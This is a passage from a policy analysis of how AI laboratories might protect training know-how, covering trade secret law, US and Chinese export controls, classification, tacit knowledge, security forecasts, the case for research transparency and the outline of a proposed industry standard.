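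A company that sues has to state what its secrets are, although the statute does not require it to label them. In California, a plaintiff under state law must identify the secret with "reasonable particularity" before it can demand the other side's documents. Few researchers write down exactly what is new about a training method while they are still changing it. A dated register of insights, with an owner for each, would help in court, and a company needs much the same register to decide how to compartmentalize its knowledge.

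### What a departing employee may take

Courts treat general knowledge, skill and experience as the employee's own, even when an employer paid for the training. If an engineer spends three years learning to recognise the early signs that a training run will fail, that ability is probably skill. The exact schedule of settings that fixed the problem in one company's model probably belongs to the company. The engineer's sense that a whole family of methods isn't worth trying is harder to classify, and courts look at how specific it is and how widely others in the field already know it.

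A trade secret doesn't become part of an employee's general skill just because the employee memorised it. In 2008 the Ohio Supreme Court ruled against an analyst who had used a memorised list to approach his former firm's clients. Taking a secret this way is hard to prove because there is no file to find.

A company might therefore prefer to keep the person away from a rival for a while. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a similar job at Quaker for about five months, on the theory that he could not help using what he knew. A California appeals court rejected this theory, known as inevitable disclosure, in 2002. The 2016 federal act also limits it by forbidding judges to bar someone from a job and by requiring that any conditions on the job rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person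 knows".

Contracts cannot fill the gap in California, where most leading American AI companies are based. Since 1872 state law has voided agreements that stop people from practising a lawful profession, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. The ban has applied no matter where the employee signed since 2024. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-compete agreements nationwide, but a Texas court set the rule aside in 2024 and the commission dropped its appeal a year later. Many other states still enforce such agreements within limits.

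The SL5 draft would have the custodians of the weights accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. In California, a company can bind them to confidentiality and pay them to take a voluntary break between jobs, but it cannot forbid them to join a competitor. A standard that relied on long non-competes to protect training recipes would therefore fail in the state where that protection matters most.

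### Why trade secret law acts mostly after the loss

An owner normally has to discover that someone has taken a secret before it can act in court. Judges can block threatened misuse, and the 2016 act allows them to order a seizure without warning in extraordinary circumstances, but both require evidence, which an employee who leaves quietly doesn't provide. No order can restore a secret once it is public. The law also permits reverse engineering and independent discovery, so a rival that has used a stolen method can claim to have found it in one of those ways.

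An engineer who steals a valuable training recipe could hardly pay damages equal to its worth. Courts can collect damages much more easily from a rival company in California than from a laboratory in Shanghai, and can hardly collect them at all from a foreign intelligence service.

The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to take precautions when they hire. Counihan and colleagues advise AI companies to make recruits certify that they hold none of a former employer's confidential material, and to set rules for recruits' first weeks in the new job. An insight standard could require both measures, since a laboratory that checks its recruits also protects its competitors' secrets.

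The 2016 act also has a whistleblower provision that would transfer easily. A person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected crime, is immune from liability. An employer that leaves this immunity out of its confidentiality agreement with an employee cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

### Export control and the whiteboard conversation

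US export rules distinguish goods, software and technology. Training code is software. The statute quoted in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) defines technology as information "in tangible or intangible form" that someone needs to develop, produce or use something else, so a training recipe can be technology even if it exists only as an explanation at a whiteboard.

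*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the deemed export rule, which gives this definition its reach. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Describing the technology aloud or letting the person look at it counts as a release. Suppose a recipe were on the list and required a licence for China. An engineer who explained it to a Chinese colleague on a work visa in San Francisco would need that licence, but would not need one to explain it to a colleague with permanent residence. The engineer could also explain it to an American who worked for a competitor without a licence, because the export rules do not depend on which company gets the information.

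Visa policy serves a similar end. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former Oxford research centre, listed visa vetting alongside export controls in a table of the US government's powers over AI, and said one purpose of vetting was to deprive a rival of insights into AI projects.

Two exclusions remove most academic work from export control rules. The first covers published information, which is anything the public can obtain without restriction, such as a journal article or a talk at an open conference. The second covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to keep confidential for commercial or security reasons. A company that guards a method as a trade secret can't claim the second exclusion, but it can free the method from control by publishing it. The owner therefore still decides whether to keep the method secret, as in RAND's framework.

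The most useful idea a standard could take from export law is release. Most company rules cover copying, sending and opening files. A rule that treated letting someone glimpse a screen or answering a question in a corridor as a transfer would suit know-how better, and a company could apply it to everyone outside a compartment, regardless of nationality.

### The US control on model weights

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to its export control list in January 2025, as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The entry, 4E091, classed the weights as technology and covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, the rule left out open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Companies based in the United States and certain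 allied countries could export most closed weights under an exception, but the rule set strict security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. The rule did not control the methods used to produce the weights.

Nobody ever had to comply with the entry, because in May 2025, two days before the compliance date, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. But Commerce did not repeal the rule, and a year later GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that it was still legally in effect.

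In June 2026, Commerce sent Anthropic a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States, could receive its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Such letters usually concern sales to particular customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, including for deemed exports, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported.

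The episode exposed two problems that would also arise for know-how. Rozenshtein points out that the weights of a model served over the internet never leave the company, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Those employees may include the researchers best able to fix whatever worried the government. Mayer Brown raises the more technical problem that technology has to be necessary for some controlled item, and the letter did not identify one. A training recipe would raise the same problem, because the trained model it helps to make is no longer on the list.

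On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule and deleted 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The preamble to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists "algorithmic theft" among the things an adversary could do with that computing power. The rule makes such theft harder to carry out with AI, but does not restrict who may learn an American company's methods.

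BIS could still control a technique quickly by using 0Y521, which Mayer Brown describes as a holding category for technology that the list does not yet cover. BIS used it in January 2020 for software that helps people train neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, so there is a precedent for controlling a training tool. That control was narrow and defined by the software's purpose. A general method for training language models would be much harder to define without also covering routine university work.

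### China's draft controls

China is moving towards controls on AI technology just as the United States has withdrawn its own control on weights. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by China's commerce and science ministries on 16 October, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, covering large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the restrictions would apply to models above two trillion parameters. The public could comment until 15 November. Until the new catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register each transfer before making it.

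As in American law, technology already in the public domain is exempt. MOFCOM told journalists in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as exporting it, while selling access to the same model over the internet would not. The ministry promised nearly automatic licences for open-source releases.

China's registration rule requires a company to register if it sells ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. An engineer who emigrates with knowledge of a method has made none of these transactions. The American deemed-export rule covers conversations that the Chinese rule, as it stands, does not.

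### Clearances and approved buildings

Classification is the strictest of the three regimes and the least available to a private company. Under Executive Order 13526 (2009), officials may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, commissioned it or controls it, so they cannot classify a training recipe that a company developed with its own money. They choose Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that disclosure could do.

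To see a classified document, a person needs a clearance, and whoever holds the document must decide that the person needs it for official work. RAND's compartments copy this second test, which any company can use without government help. But a company cannot simply apply for a clearance, because a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for particular work. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's ownership, including foreign investors, has senior managers cleared, and inspects the site. If the agency later withdraws its approval, the company loses its classified contracts. No AI company's safety framework subjects it to a comparable outside check.

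Officials mark each paragraph separately, so readers can tell which parts of a report are sensitive. They also set a release date, which defaults to ten years ahead if they can't identify an earlier one. Paragraph marks would suit research write-ups, where a page of ordinary results may contain one valuable setting. The release dates would have to be much sooner, because computing needs that halve every eight months fall about 33,000-fold in ten years.

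The duty of secrecy lasts for life, but it restricts what people disclose and leaves them free to choose their next employer. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without submitting it for review, even though the government had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. Researchers at a private laboratory would probably see lifelong prior review of everything they write as a reason to work elsewhere. A duty covering named techniques until a set date would be easier to defend and would not conflict with California's ban on non-competes.

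### Information that is secret from its creation

Information about nuclear weapons is the exception to the rule that the government can classify only its own information. Under the Atomic Energy Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on the production of the material for them, is Restricted Data unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. On the government's reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home could not lawfully publish it.

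The courts have barely tested whether secrecy law can block publication of information put together without classified sources. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author, Howard Morland, had based on unclassified sources and interviews. Before the appeal court could rule, other publications printed similar information and the government dropped the case.

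Congress would have to pass a new law to make any AI technique secret in this way, and such a law would suit AI research poorly. The government built the first nuclear laboratories and controlled the supply of fissile material, whereas AI research developed in companies and universities that publish, in many countries. Researchers working independently may also find the same training method at about the same time. The law would also face strong constitutional objections. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that a licensing scheme for weights should include free-speech protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The case for such protections is stronger for a written explanation of a method, which is clearly speech.

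### What documents fail to pass on

All three regimes assume that information is what needs protecting. Sociologists who study laboratories have found that written information often isn't enough to reproduce a technology. In the early 1970s, Harry Collins followed British groups trying to build a new type of gas laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and the groups that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

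Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which draws on interviews with designers at the American laboratories. The designers said their work relied on judgement learned over years beside experienced colleagues, above all about whether a change to a tested design was small enough to trust. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if testing stopped and the experienced designers retired without successors, a country could lose much of its ability to make sophisticated weapons, even if it kept every document, and would then have to reinvent part of what it once knew.

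The history of espionage gives their argument some support. Even with Klaus Fuchs's detailed description of the plutonium bomb, Soviet scientists took four years to test their copy, longer than Los Alamos had taken from its opening to its first test. But the Soviet programme was short of uranium, which probably explains much of the delay, so the comparison can't show how much was due to missing skill.

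A clearer case comes from the American programme. In the 2000s the government needed to make more of a classified material, codenamed Fogbank, for an ageing warhead. It had kept few records and most of the original workers had gone. When staff rebuilt the process, the product did not behave as it should. Los Alamos later traced the fault to modern purification, which removed an impurity that the material needed. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records might have omitted it.

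AI know-how is probably easier to pass on than weapons-design know-how. Training code runs the same way for anyone, and a thief can test a stolen method on a small model in hours, whereas a weapons designer might have waited months for a test. MacKenzie and Spinardi noted that skills become easier to pass on once someone has built them into equipment or software. A recipe fully written into code is an example. But choosing settings for a model ten times larger than any before it still depends on people who have seen large training runs go wrong. A thief who has the code but cannot make it work at that size has good reason to recruit one of them, and if the thief is an American company making an ordinary job offer, none of the three regimes prevents the hire.

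## Arguments for and against securing know-how

A rival can legally acquire much of a laboratory's know-how by hiring its staff, so anyone who wants stronger protection has to show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. RAND takes no position on whether they do. People who take a position mostly disagree about how long a technique stays valuable, how much of its value security can preserve, and how much secrecy slows research or hides dangers from outsiders.

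### Aschenbrenner's case for protection

In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, published after OpenAI dismissed him, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for locking down AI laboratories. He thought research secrets needed protection against foreign states years before model weights did. In his view, a thief who stole GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have gained little without the methods used to train the model. But he believed the laboratories were already inventing the techniques for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and that China could use those techniques in every later model.

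He measured the value of the secrets in computing power. He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. American export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs, and leaks were roughly offsetting that increase. If American laboratories kept their secrets, he expected their advantage to grow to the equivalent of 10 to 100 times the computing power.

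If algorithmic progress is worth a threefold gain in computing power each year, a developer needs about two years of techniques that its rival neither steals nor finds for itself to gain a tenfold advantage, and about four years to gain a hundredfold one. The gap has been smaller than that. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. At Aschenbrenner's rate, nine months of algorithmic progress is worth a little over twice the computing power, which supports his comparison with export controls much better than it supports his higher figures.

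Aschenbrenner also predicted that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has ended, but outsiders can't tell whether he was right, because Chinese laboratories could have stayed within months of the frontier through theft, published research, distillation or their own inventions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek to show how good techniques can make up for a shortage of chips. DeepSeek came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing. The example also shows that a rival can invent some of those techniques itself.

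He thought the secrets were defensible because only dozens of people at a laboratory need the details of any one breakthrough, although thousands had access. He compared laboratories to quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage for years even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. The comparison has two weaknesses. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street sued a rival, Millennium, alleging that two departing traders had taken a valuable strategy with them, and the firms later settled. Trading firms also rely on long paid non-compete agreements, which California does not enforce.

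Aschenbrenner's historical example comes from the Second World War. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got the same measurement wrong. With no published result to check it against, the German project pursued heavy water. Aschenbrenner considers the secrecy decisive. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, worked out that impurities could explain Bothe's result. The army still preferred heavy water because very pure graphite seemed too expensive. Secrecy probably helped, but it is hard to say how much.

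### The AI 2027 Security Forecast

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, tried to put numbers on the problem. His forecast supports Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Dean gave weights and secrets separate ratings 15 months before RAND published its insight levels. Both of his scales have five steps, matching RAND's five classes of attacker:

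- For weights, a company reaches a level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping that class of attacker from stealing a frontier model within two months.
- For secrets, it needs a 95 percent chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes of information from the past month. Ten kilobytes is about three pages of text.

The definition of secrets is precise enough that it could be shown to be wrong, unlike RAND's descriptions. But any laboratory would find it hard to apply, because researchers often don't know which of a month's results matter most until much later.

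Dean expected secrets to be much harder to protect than weights. About a thousand employees at a leading American company had broad access to the secrets, and he thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get something important. He also estimated that stealing weights would take about a million times as much bandwidth as stealing secrets, but his own figures, 2 terabytes for weights and 1 kilobyte a month for secrets, give a ratio of two billion.

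In Dean's forecast, the leading American company reaches the top security level for weights around the end of 2027 and for secrets only in 2028. The main obstacle is spies. Dean assumed that about 0.5 percent of staff with access were already leaking to the other side, roughly the rate among the Manhattan Project's thousand most important people, and that the share would peak at 1 percent in 2026. He expected the company to cut the number of people with access from about 2,000 to 200 and then to 100.

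If each person has a 1 percent chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy is 87 percent among 200 people and 63 percent among 100, so shortening the access list is not enough. Dean's forecast depends on the final cut removing the last spy's access, and after that on moving researchers, isolating networks and having AI systems monitor the staff. He drew partly on anonymous polls of security professionals, and he called many of his predictions highly uncertain.

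He also predicted that American companies would do little about office and staff security through 2026. OpenAI's tents suggest that they did somewhat more than he expected. But *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in October that hired testers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff chat service, through flaws in other companies' software. Dean had expected secrets to leak from chat services, among other places.

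### How the forecasters' views have moved

Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They raised that figure to about 75 percent in July.

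Their forecast dates then moved earlier. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group made only a slight change in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Dean, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

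If Dean's 2028 date for secrets still holds, the automated researcher will arrive first. Lifland and colleagues expect that China will "probably be able to steal the training recipe", and maybe the weights. They conclude that the industry should pause or slow down, which would also give security time to catch up.

### Weights first, secrets soon after

Others would reverse Aschenbrenner's order and secure weights before algorithmic secrets. They argue that once AI makes research about ten times faster, a laboratory must be able to protect its weights from a priority operation by a top state, and its algorithmic secrets very soon afterwards. They say it would also have to stop outsiders from secretly running its models on the laboratory's computers, for example to design weapons.

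The two orders of priority are compatible if they apply at different times. While people do most of the research, a stolen technique stays useful longer than a stolen model. Once a model does the research, a thief who has its weights can use it to produce new techniques, so the theft of weights becomes the greater loss. Securing weights first is also more feasible, since a company can isolate a file sooner than it can isolate its researchers. But it does little to protect techniques invented in the meantime, which may include those needed to automate research.

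### How fast techniques go out of date

A technique loses value as everyone else improves. RAND's estimate of a roughly threefold efficiency gain each year covers language models from 2012 to 2023. Newer estimates differ greatly, partly because they measure different things.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, also estimates about threefold, but for the cost of running models. It uses the prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both estimates with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes how closely they agree. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one figure is about training models and another is about running them.

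*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) extrapolates from experiments with small models to larger ones. It accounts for a total gain of about 3,360-fold over a decade, or 2.2-fold a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports a lower rate, about 1.6-fold a year, with the data and the model's size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher rate, based on the least computing that any model has needed to reach a given capability.

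Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Time for average progress to match a recipe that halves computing |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 18 months |
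| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | 10 months |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | about 3× | 8 months |
| Amodei's guess | 4× | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | under 4 months |
| MIRI, catch-up progress | 60× | 2 months |

The range matters because a company that expects its recipe to last 18 months can justify much more security than one that expects it to last two months. But none of these figures measures how fast a rival would progress if nothing leaked, because followers learn from the leaders' published papers and products. MIRI's figure most closely reflects a follower's experience and probably includes the most borrowed knowledge.

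A few advances are also far larger than the average. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 percent of the gains (measured logarithmically) to the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, and most of the rest to the Chinchilla result. A researcher could explain either idea in a conversation. So the rare ideas that stay valuable for years are among the hardest to keep secret, while a typical trick may hardly be worth protecting.

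Those experiments also show that an idea can be more useful to a thief with more computers. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in the smaller runs that Epoch AI cites, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A small group that stole such an idea would gain much less from it than a state with large data centres would.

Epoch AI's review also suggests that better data may account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. If so, much of the value may lie in the datasets that RAND's insight levels leave out.

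### Rediscovery, determined states and unwelcome rules

Sceptics argue that rivals will find the same ideas anyway. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months and with less computing power, although OpenAI had released o1 but not its training method. Rediscovery limits the value of secrecy but does not eliminate it. If a rival would need six months to find a technique, stealing it on the first day could shorten the owner's lead by up to six months.

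The short life of most techniques also helps the defender, because a company only needs to keep them secret for a limited time. Suppose a recipe halves computing needs and stays ahead of average progress for eight months. Security that delays its theft from the second month to the eighth preserves nearly all of its value. This argument doesn't apply to an idea as important as the transformer, which would still be worth stealing years later.

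A more pessimistic objection is that a determined state will break in whatever a company does. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China already had nightly downloads of all American AI research. He offered no evidence. Even if he were right, new security would still protect whatever the laboratories discover next. Aschenbrenner answers that China probably hasn't yet made AI laboratories its highest priority, so security only has to stay ahead of its current effort. He agrees that companies couldn't withstand a top-priority operation without government help.

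Some sceptics with security experience think that even government help would fail, because nobody can protect a file in daily use from such an operation for two years. They would put more effort into limiting the harm after a theft. They also doubt that a company would accept the necessary isolation. In their experience, organisations that ask for the highest level of security refuse the measures it requires, adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. A company that did accept the measures might fall behind one that didn't.

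Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, agree that the market won't solve this. They expect the strictest protections to be too expensive for any single company, to slow its work and to put off researchers used to Silicon Valley's openness. They see this as a reason for government involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also describes frontier research as vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage. The objection is strongest against RAND's fourth and fifth levels, since companies already use many of the measures in the lower levels.

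### The case for openness

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a radical alternative to secrecy. Its *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency" as part of a deal in which the United States and China slow AI development and verify each other's compliance. Companies would publish nearly all their code, algorithms and experiments as they worked, but would keep weights, some training data and some settings secret.

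The plan is designed to use the difference in size between weights and ideas. Limiting data leaving the research centres to about one megabyte per second would make the theft of a two-terabyte model take at least 23 days, but would barely delay the theft of a training recipe.

Dean's forecast described what he expected companies to do, so this isn't quite a reversal of it. The group still wants weights secured against states, but it now considers top-level security for algorithms "incredibly difficult". It guesses that 14 percent of algorithmic progress would leak even if researchers lived on site and could send nothing out, 47 percent if they could come and go, and 67 percent under full transparency. The last figure is below 100 because part of the progress is in datasets that would stay secret. The group calls these very rough guesses and notes that its members are not security experts.

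It gives three main reasons for accepting the leaks. Outside scientists could check a company's safety claims, which regulators would otherwise have to judge with help from the company's own staff. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms if competitors immediately saw each one. And nobody could secretly train a model to serve a particular company or government, which would make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power.

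*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR staff member, gives some direct evidence of how secrecy affects scrutiny. METR assessed the risk that AI companies could lose control of their models. It had to justify each question in advance, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. For months, only a few METR staff could see all the answers, and when the others gained access, they raised many new considerations. This is one evaluator's experience, but it shows how secrecy can keep an assessor from finding problems that nobody thought to ask about.

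Publishing also has large downsides. The same writer concedes that full transparency would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead over China. The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US government to oppose it, and worries that companies might avoid safety research that could make them look bad. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), a paper that favours transparency, lists other objections that sceptics raise, including harm to privacy and national defence.

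Openness could also make racing worse. If everyone has the same algorithms, more competitors are close to the front, and each has less room to pause for safety. The AI Futures Project's plan relies on a US–China deal to prevent this by limiting how fast anyone may go. Without a deal, publication would remove the leader's advantage but not stop the race, so the case for total transparency is much weaker today than under the plan.

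Delaney and Acharya propose a compromise in which companies would tell the US government more about their most capable internal models and security plans while protecting both from rivals and foreign states. This would preserve some oversight but exclude the public, and every official who learns a technique could leak it.

### What the decision turns on

These arguments fit into one inequality. Stronger security is worthwhile if

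(*p* × *L* − *D*) × *V* > *C*

| Term | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Months of lead that know-how gives its owner if none leaks | Gaps between laboratories are observable, but they also reflect chips, data and distillation |
| *p* | Extra share of that lead that the security preserves | Guesses only |
| *D* | Months of the owner's own progress lost to the restrictions | No published figure from an AI laboratory |
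| *V* | Value of one month of lead | Unmeasured, and people disagree about whether it is positive |
| *C* | Cost of the outside research and scrutiny lost | Accounts from evaluators, but no figure |

Researchers have repeatedly measured only one part of this, the rate of algorithmic progress, which helps to estimate *L*. If security loses more months than it preserves, the left side is negative, and a higher value for each month makes it more negative. Aschenbrenner makes this comparison in his reply to those who fear slower research. He would rather keep the lead and 90 percent of the speed than move at full speed and have everything stolen.

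As a rough example, suppose know-how accounts for the whole nine-month gap that Ahmed reports. Moving from total transparency to the strictest regime cuts the AI Futures Project's leak estimate by 53 percentage points, which would preserve 4.8 months of the gap. A 20 percent slowdown in research over two years would cancel that gain. Compared with the regime in which researchers come and go, the strictest one would preserve only 3 months, which a slowdown of about 12 percent would cancel. Confining researchers to a site could easily slow research by more than that.

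The deepest disagreement is over how much a month of lead is worth. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave time to make AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force a reckless race. Someone who fears that one company or government will use its lead to take control might value a month at zero or less, and then no security measure would be worth even a small cost.

Whether securing know-how is worthwhile also depends on who decides. A company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone loses ground to all its competitors, domestic and foreign. If the government imposes the same rules on all American laboratories, the slowdown puts them at a disadvantage only against foreign rivals. The government would also consider the harm from lost scrutiny, which a company can ignore.

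## What a standard for know-how would need to contain

A company protecting some of its know-how needs rules that its staff can follow and an outsider can check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide much of the material for such rules, but they wrote their measures for companies to use internally, not as an industry standard or a basis for regulation. The ten clauses below come closer to serving those two purposes. The proposals in the table's last column are new, as are the deadlines and thresholds in the text, except where I name a source.

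| Clause | Taken from existing documents | Proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| Register | ISL3 records of each compartment | An entry for each technique, with an owner |
| Entry and lapse | RAND's six properties; release dates for US classified documents | A numerical threshold and an end date |
| Datasets and plans | The EU Code's third draft, which named training data | Separate rules for each |
| Access | ISL2 to ISL4 measures | A ceiling on people with full knowledge |
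| AI systems | ISL2 review of training on internal notes; ISL4 ban on outside coding assistants | Limits on the company's own agents, and a leak test |
| Joining and leaving | ISL2 exit procedures; lawyers' advice on hiring | A two-year log review |
| Suppliers | RAND's list of vendors; SL5 draft | Coverage of data-labelling firms |
| Publication | ISL4 review | A deadline and a required reason |
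| Leaks | ISL3 and ISL4 monitoring and canaries | A duty to report lost know-how |
| Exemptions | ISL2 whistleblower channel; US trade secret law | Safety findings and outside evaluators |

### A register of protected knowledge

The company would keep a dated list of the know-how it protects. Each entry would have a codename, an owner, a sentence on what is new, the location of every authorised copy and the names of the people who know the whole method. At ISL3 a company already documents its compartments, but one compartment might hold a method worth hundreds of millions of dollars alongside fifty worth nothing. Listing methods separately lets the company apply strict rules only to the valuable one.

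Copies are the hardest part to track. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to copies in researchers' local notebooks, email attachments, chat logs, abandoned branches of code and drafts of conference papers. To check the register, an auditor could pick ten settings from the latest large training run and ask why each is or is not listed. The auditor could also pick ten entries and search the company's systems for unlisted copies of them.

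A complete register would also be a valuable target for theft, so the central list should hold only codenames, owners and dates, with each description kept in its own compartment. The register is more likely to fail by going out of date, because researchers change their methods every week and gain little from updating a form.

### What enters the register and when it lapses

RAND's definition covers techniques that "materially" improve AI systems and sets no threshold. A standard could base one on how fast the field moves. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every *h* months, a technique that saves a fraction *s* of the computing puts its owner ahead of average progress by

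lead = *h* × log₂(1 / (1 − *s*)) months

| Computing saved | Lead if needs halve every 8 months | Lead if needs fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 0.3 months |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 30% | 4.1 months | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 8.0 months | 3.6 months |

A company might register any technique worth at least a month of progress. That means a saving in computing of about 8 percent at RAND's rate of progress, or about 17 percent at Epoch AI's best guess. For a technique that improves a model instead of saving computing, the company can estimate how much extra computing would have produced the same improvement.

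The formula also gives a lapse date. When the lead runs out, the entry closes and the material opens to all research staff, unless the owner gives a written reason to renew it. Renewal will sometimes be justified, because a few techniques keep adding to the work that follows them. Under this formula, the transformer's entry would have lapsed long before the transformer stopped being useful. An entry also closes immediately if the method is published or a product makes it obvious.

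An auditor can check the dates by looking up when each lapsed technique, or an equivalent, became public. If most became public well before their entries closed, the company is keeping secrets too long. Companies will probably err in that direction, because secret projects look important and managers rarely get into trouble for registering too much.

### Datasets and research plans

RAND left training data out of its 2024 study and raw datasets out of its 2026 definition. Under this clause, a company would register a dataset if it paid for the contents or if its choice of data reveals a method. Public web text needs protection from tampering but doesn't need to be kept secret.

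Because datasets are files, some of the controls for weights also work on them. One million comparisons of a model's answers, at 2 kilobytes each, would take about four and a half hours to copy out over a connection limited to 1 megabit per second. But a thousand would take 16 seconds, and a competitor could probably work out the grading instructions from that many. The clause therefore has to limit who can read even a sample. A tester can check this by trying to copy a thousand records with an ordinary researcher's account.

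A research plan sets out what a company will try next, how it will divide its computing power and which directions it has abandoned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention future research directions only as an example of a separate compartment. Plans are hard to contain because finance staff, board members and chip buyers need parts of them. The company can write a budget version without the technical reasons, and an auditor can check who opened the full version against the list of approved readers. Readers of the budget version can still learn something about the plan if it shows one team's computing power tripling.

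### Limits on access

RAND's measures on access are well developed, and a standard could adopt the ISL3 lists and approvals unchanged. It would add a limit on how many people may know a whole method. Once the number reaches that limit, the owner would have to remove somebody or justify a higher limit.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also describe ways to limit what a thief finds in the files. Working copies can expire when a project ends. Software can store the parts of a recipe separately, assemble them only while a job is running and then delete the assembled copy, so a thief who copies one repository gets only a fragment. To test all this, the company could give a skilled outsider an ordinary employee's account for a week and ask them to reconstruct a registered method.

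One ISL4 measure works against the ceiling. It requires staff with high privileges to take holidays and rotate duties so that a stand-in can notice misuse, but each stand-in may also learn what the absent person knew. Rotation suits system administrators, who can do their jobs without understanding the method, much better than it suits the method's inventors.

Access lists record who has permission to open files, but a colleague can explain a method in conversation without opening any, and no test of the systems will detect that.

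### AI systems that read research

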